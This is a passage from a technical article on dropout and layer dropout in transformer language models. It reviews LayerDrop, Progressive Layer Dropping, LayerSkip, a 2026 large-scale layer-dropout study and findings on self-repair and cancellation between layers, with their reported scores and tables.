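EntroDrop had the best mathematics score with each model, but only by 0.2 to 0.5 points over the next best method, and the paper does not report how much scores varied across repeated runs. On programming tasks with the smallest model, masking easy tokens scored almost the same as masking random ones (32.97 against 32.90). Masking more tokens kept lowering validation loss even after it had begun to hurt mathematics accuracy, another case where lower loss did not mean higher accuracy.

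Ordinary dropout matched weight decay on the programming tasks, where both scored 30.67, compared with 29.00 when neither was added. But it cut the small model's instruction-following score from 42.4 to 13.5. In the mathematics experiment, the same score fell from 44.3 to 35.5. The two larger models' scores changed much less. The damage may have occurred because dropout was added to an already trained model, whose units had learned to work with all the others present. If so, the harm came from separating co-adapted units, like the drop in performance Yosinski's group saw when they separated layers. But neither Wang's group nor the other studies of repeated data measured dependence between units. Their results show that dropout can reduce overfitting in language models, but not that it does so by preventing co-adaptation.

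## Dropping layers in language models, 2019 to 2026

Layer dropout is stochastic depth applied to a language model. A "layer" here is a complete transformer block, including its attention and feed-forward layers. In language models, the main aim shifted from reducing overfitting to making layers less dependent on one another, so that a trained model can skip some of them and run faster. Layer dropout can therefore be useful even in single-pass training, where Houjun Liu and colleagues found that dropping individual units is harmful.

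### LayerDrop

Fan, Grave and Joulin (2019), in *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout*, wanted to train one large transformer that users could shorten afterwards without retraining it. Their method, LayerDrop, skips every layer with the same probability throughout training. If users plan to keep r of N layers, the drop rate that matches training to the shortened model is

1 − r/N,

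or 0.5 for a model cut in half. The group used 0.2 in almost all experiments and recommended 0.5 for very small final models.

The 2019 LayerDrop paper usually shortened a trained model by deleting every other layer. It used this pattern as a rule for pruning, although later papers describe it as the way LayerDrop drops layers during training. A 16-layer language model cut to 8 layers had a perplexity of 20.8 on validation text, and further training improved that only to 20.6. Transformers trained without LayerDrop did poorly after similar cuts. Deleting consecutive layers was also harmful, especially when they made up the first or last half of the model.

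LayerDrop still worked as a regulariser on small datasets. It lowered the 16-layer model's test perplexity on WikiText-103 from 18.7 to 18.3. It changed the accuracy of RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained on much more text, by at most 0.4 percentage points on each of four language tests. It helped shortened models more consistently. After both were fine-tuned, a RoBERTa model cut to six layers did better than a six-layer model trained from scratch on three of the four tests.

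### Progressive Layer Dropping

A year later, *Accelerating Training of Transformer-Based Language Models with Progressive Layer Dropping* (Zhang and He, 2020) used layer dropout to train BERT faster. Skipping layers at random made training unstable. Zhang and He fixed this by applying layer normalisation only to the input of each attention and feed-forward layer, so that the residual connection passes its signal on unchanged.

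The drop rate rises with depth and over time. For layer i of L, at step t of T, it is

(i/L) × 0.5 × (1 − e^(−100t/T)).

The last factor reaches 99% of its final value after about 5% of training, so the rate is almost constant from then on. At that rate, a 12-layer BERT uses 8.75 layers per step on average.

Zhang and He began training without dropping any layers because they thought that removing layers early would "disturb the positive co-adaption process". They wanted to protect co-adaptation until the layers' roles had stabilised, whereas Hinton's group had seen it as something to prevent.

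Their model reached a slightly higher score than the original BERT on GLUE, a collection of language tests, in 15.6 hours instead of 38.5. Skipped layers account for only part of this 2.5-fold speed-up, since they reduced the time per example by 24%. The rest came from needing fewer examples. The new model also had a learning rate ten times higher, at which the original BERT failed to train. These GLUE scores, all after full-length training, separate the changes:

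| Version of BERT | GLUE score |
|---|---|
| Original | 82.1 |
| Normalisation moved | 80.2 |
| Normalisation moved, higher learning rate | 82.6 |
| The same, with a constant drop rate | 82.7 |
| The same, with a rate rising over time only | 82.7 |
| The same, with a rate rising over time and with depth | 83.2 |

The normalisation and learning rate accounted for 0.5 of the total gain of 1.1 points. Layer dropout added the other 0.6, nearly all of it from varying the dropout rate with depth. Raising the dropout rate over time did not improve the score, but it kept training stable at lower numerical precision.

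### LayerSkip and early exit

A model can also save time through early exit, which means sending the result of a middle layer straight to the output and skipping the remaining layers. Ordinary models are bad at this. In *LayerSkip*, Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) ran the 32-layer Llama 1 7B on one programming prompt and found that it needed 23.45 layers per token on average to reach its final prediction. Even a perfect rule for when to stop would have saved only about 26% of the computation.

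LayerSkip makes two changes to training. The first is layer dropout at a rate of

highest rate × (2^(l/(L − 1)) − 1),

where l counts the layers from 0. With a highest rate of 0.1, the usual value, a layer halfway through the model has a rate of about 0.04. For models trained from scratch, the rate also rises over time along the same curve. The second change is an extra loss that scores the predictions made from earlier layers.

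The group at Meta applied this recipe to existing Llama models by continuing their training. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each, when the models use all their layers or only the first half:

| Model | All layers, before | All layers, after | Half, before | Half, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 46.0% | 43.1% | 38.9% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 55.2% | 53.7% | 49.2% | 52.9% |
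| Llama 3 8B | 66.5% | 60.5% | 27.6% | 38.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 31.2% | 24.8% | 25.8% | 25.9% |

The full models scored 1.5 to 6.4 points lower, which left the smallest one at the level of guessing. Layer dropout may not account for all of this decline, because training also used the extra loss term, and the "before" models had not had the additional training on new text.

Early exit improved more at predicting ordinary text. At the halfway point of Llama 2 7B, perplexity on Wikipedia fell from 1,900 to 8.1, compared with 4.3 for the full model. The half model still did poorly on open questions, answering 4% correctly on one test, compared with 25% for the original full model.

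LayerSkip uses early exit only to produce a first draft. The early layers generate several tokens, and the remaining layers check them all in one pass and correct the first mistake. This method, called self-speculative decoding, made text generation 1.34 to 2.16 times faster with the Llama 2 models.

### The 2026 study

None of this settled whether layer dropout belongs in the training of large language models from scratch. Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Drop Dropout*, addressed the question with more than 2,400 training runs. Seven of the nine researchers work at Cerebras, a maker of AI hardware, and all the pretraining ran on its machines. The models have 271 million to 8.2 billion weights, and the largest trained on about 160 billion tokens. (The introduction gives maximums of 3.9 billion weights and 116 billion tokens, but the experiments include the larger run.)

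The study combines the skip rule of stochastic depth with the scaling of inverted dropout. For each text sequence in a batch, a layer with input x and drop rate p outputs

x + m/(1 − p) × F(x),

where F(x) is the layer's own contribution and m is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise.

Dividing by 1 − p matters because the layers' contributions add up. If 40 layers each add 1 to the signal, a drop rate of 0.5 leaves about 20 of them and cuts the total to about 20, so the network behaves like a shallower one. Doubling the remaining layers' contributions brings the average back to 40. Without this correction, each drop rate changes the size of the activations and needs its own learning rate, weight decay and batch size. When the correction was used, the best settings for the 271-million-weight model stayed about the same at most drop rates, though the best learning rate and weight decay were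 lower at very high ones. The software for LayerDrop and LayerSkip did not rescale, so some earlier losses of accuracy may have come from poorly matched settings.

The group also found that a separate mask for each sequence gave a lower loss than one mask for the whole batch. Dropping whole layers worked slightly better than dropping attention and feed-forward layers independently, with validation losses of 2.367 against 2.377 at 271 million weights and 2.170 against 2.174 at 503 million. Fan's group had seen no large difference between the two methods, and the new gaps are small enough that repeated runs might not reproduce them.

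### Schedules compared at equal steps

Layer dropout can look helpful or harmful depending on whether a comparison fixes the number of training steps or the amount of computation. Two models trained for the same number of steps see the same amount of text, but the one with layer dropout uses less computation. It can therefore take more steps and see more text if both models are given equal computation.

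A constant drop rate was clearly harmful when models were trained for the same number of steps. In the comparison of whole and partial layers, dropping whole layers at a rate of 0.1 raised validation loss by 3.2% at 271 million weights and 2.8% at 503 million. In another experiment in the study, the increases were only 1.6% and 1.5% at that rate, and about 3% at 0.2. The first comparison may therefore have used 0.2, although its table gives 0.1.

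Changing the schedule removed most of the harm. These are the increases in validation loss relative to dense models, meaning models trained without layer dropout. All schedules save 10% of the training computation, not counting the conversion of tokens to and from numbers:

| Rate across layers | Rate over training | 271 million weights | 503 million | 906 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Constant | 1.62% | 1.48% | 1.26% |
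| Rising with depth | Constant | 1.52% | 1.08% | 1.01% |
| Rising with depth | Rising | 2.75% | 2.95% | 3.15% |
| Rising with depth | Falling | 0.82% | 0.28% | 0.10% |

The best schedule is the reverse over time of what Zhang and He had used. At step t of T, layer l has a drop rate of

highest rate × l/(L − 1) × (1 − t/(T − 1)).

The average drop rate over all layers and training steps is a quarter of the highest rate, so a highest rate of 0.4 saves 10% of the layer computation. In a 40-layer model with a highest rate of 0.8, an average of 24 layers are active at the start of training, 32 halfway through and all 40 at the end.

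Elhoushi and colleagues suggest that this works like growing a network during training, which also saved computation for vision transformers in *Growing to See*. Preventing overfitting is an unlikely explanation in single-pass training. At a saving of 5%, the model with 503 million weights had a marginally higher loss than the dense model, and the one with 906 million was better by only 0.06%, which could easily be chance. The group nevertheless reports beating the dense models at both sizes.

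### What the saved computation is worth

The largest runs used much higher drop rates. At 1.8 billion weights, a maximum drop rate of 0.6 saved 15% of the computation and lowered the loss from 1.849 to 1.836. At 3.9 billion weights, a rate of 0.8 saved 20% and raised the loss from 1.732 to 1.745. The headline saving of 25% comes from the 8.2-billion-weight model, trained with a maximum rate of 0.99 to a loss of 1.663. The group did not train a dense model of that size, so nobody knows how dropping layers affected its accuracy.

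The 1.8-billion-weight model with layer dropout had a lower loss than the dense model, but it scored lower on nine of eleven practical tests and tied on the other two. Its average score was about 0.7 percentage points lower. At 3.9 billion weights, the two models' average scores were practically the same.

At equal computation, the group's runs with layer dropout have a lower loss than its dense runs for most of training. But they are also further through their learning-rate schedule, and if the learning rate falls during training, as it usually does, this alone lowers their loss. A fairer test would train a dense model for fewer steps, with the schedule shortened to match.

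If loss falls steadily with the logarithm of computation between the two dense models, a dense model trained with 20% less computation than the larger one would have a loss of about 1.75, almost exactly what layer dropout achieved with the same computation. Extending the trend to 8.2 billion weights predicts a dense loss of about 1.63, compared with 1.663 for the model with layer dropout. Two models are weak evidence for a trend, but they give no reason to think that the 25% saving came without a higher loss. Layer dropout did better at 1.8 billion weights, where it reached a lower loss than the dense model with less computation.

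Most of these models trained on 20 tokens per weight. When smaller models trained for longer, the falling schedule typically kept the loss within about 0.5% of the dense loss. Commercial models often train for much longer still. Llama 2 7B, for example, trained on 2 trillion tokens, nearly 300 per weight.

Layer dropout is easier to justify when the finished model has to run quickly. When it used some of its own layers to write drafts, the 3.9-billion-weight model generated text 1.54 times faster, compared with 1.02 times for the dense model. The 8.2-billion-weight model reached 1.55 times. The best way to drop layers during training depends on which layers the finished model will skip. Raising the drop rate with depth prepares a model for early exit, while dropping only alternate layers prepares it better for skipping middle layers but does not help with early exit.

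### Self-repair without dropout

If layer dropout makes layers less dependent on one another, models trained without it should be fragile, and they are, though less uniformly than one might expect. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023) studied a 32-layer language model with 7 billion weights, trained without any dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport a named person plays. For each prompt, they replaced one attention layer's output with its output for a different prompt, and measured the change in the score of the model's top-ranked next word.

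Later layers partly made up for the damage. Another attention layer often contributed more to the preferred word's score than before, and some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower that score, lowered it less. When the removed layer was in the middle of the network, these two effects together restored about 70% of the lost score. Removing a layer that had contributed 2 points, for example, would lower the score by only about 0.6.

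Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout caused such self-repair in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues showed that it can arise without dropout, though dropout could still strengthen it. They do not know why it develops, since an ordinary model never loses a layer in use. Their experiment covered only factual recall and the loss of one layer's output at a time.

The late feed-forward layers resemble unit 2 in the two-unit example, because they subtract part of what another component adds. But unit 2 keeps subtracting when unit 1 is missing, whereas these layers respond to the signal they receive, so their correction shrinks when there is less to correct. This kind of dependence makes a network sturdier, unlike the kind in the two-unit example, which makes it more fragile.

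### Neighbouring layers that cancel

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues found a similar pattern throughout many current models in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026). They compared the direction of each layer's contribution with that of the next. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, neighbouring layers partly cancelled each other, with an average cosine of about −0.2, where −1 means opposite directions and 0 means unrelated ones. The pattern was absent early in the training of OLMo 7B, appeared about a fifth of the way through and then grew stronger.

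To check whether one layer responds to the other, the group rescaled a layer's contribution before the next layer received it. The larger the contribution, the more strongly the next layer opposed it. The next layer reversed some parts of the contribution almost completely and strengthened others. The group proposes, but has not tested, that one layer produces several interpretations of a word and the next removes those that do not fit the context.

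The two families without this pattern were GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi. Patrawala and colleagues note that both designs include dropout after the attention and feed-forward layers, and suggest that this may be the reason. The idea fits Helmbold and Long's finding that dropout penalises large contributions that cancel each other out. But the families also differ in other ways, so only training the same model with and without dropout could show whether dropout is the cause.

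### How the two kinds of model degrade

A network that works well with a single part missing can still perform poorly with many layers missing, as experiments on residual networks had already shown for images. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) reports that LLaDA, a diffusion language model, kept 94% of its score on school mathematics problems when it skipped eight carefully chosen layers, but only 40% when the selection could include consecutive layers. The choice of layers also affects which abilities the model keeps. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) reports that removing late layers better preserved skill at particular tasks, while removing middle layers better preserved the ability to predict ordinary text.

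The 2026 layer-dropout study allows a direct comparison, because it applied the same cuts to models trained with and without layer dropout. These are the validation losses:

| Layers in use | 1.8 billion weights, dense | 1.8 billion, layer dropout | 3.9 billion, dense | 3.9 billion, layer dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.849 | 1.836 | 1.732 | 1.745 |
| First three quarters | 3.943 | 2.329 | 3.834 | 2.143 |
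| Every other layer | 4.260 | 2.282 | 6.446 | 2.129 |

Removing every other layer raises the perplexity of the larger dense model from about 6 to about 630, but only from about 6 to 8 when the model is trained with layer dropout. Perplexity rises more in the larger dense model than in the smaller one, so size alone does not make layers interchangeable.

This robustness lasted even though the drop rate had fallen to zero by the end of training. For the same saving in computation, models trained with a falling rate were about as good at early exit as those trained with a constant one. Unlike the weights in the two-unit example, the layers evidently did not become fully dependent on one another again, but they had little time to do so because the rate was close to zero only in the last part of training.

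Layer dropout therefore makes layers less dependent on one another, at least when layers are removed in ways that resemble its training. But with all layers present, the dense model with 3.9 billion weights predicted new text slightly better than its more robust counterpart. The dense model's layers depended heavily on one another, but this did not make it overfit and did harm only when layers were removed.
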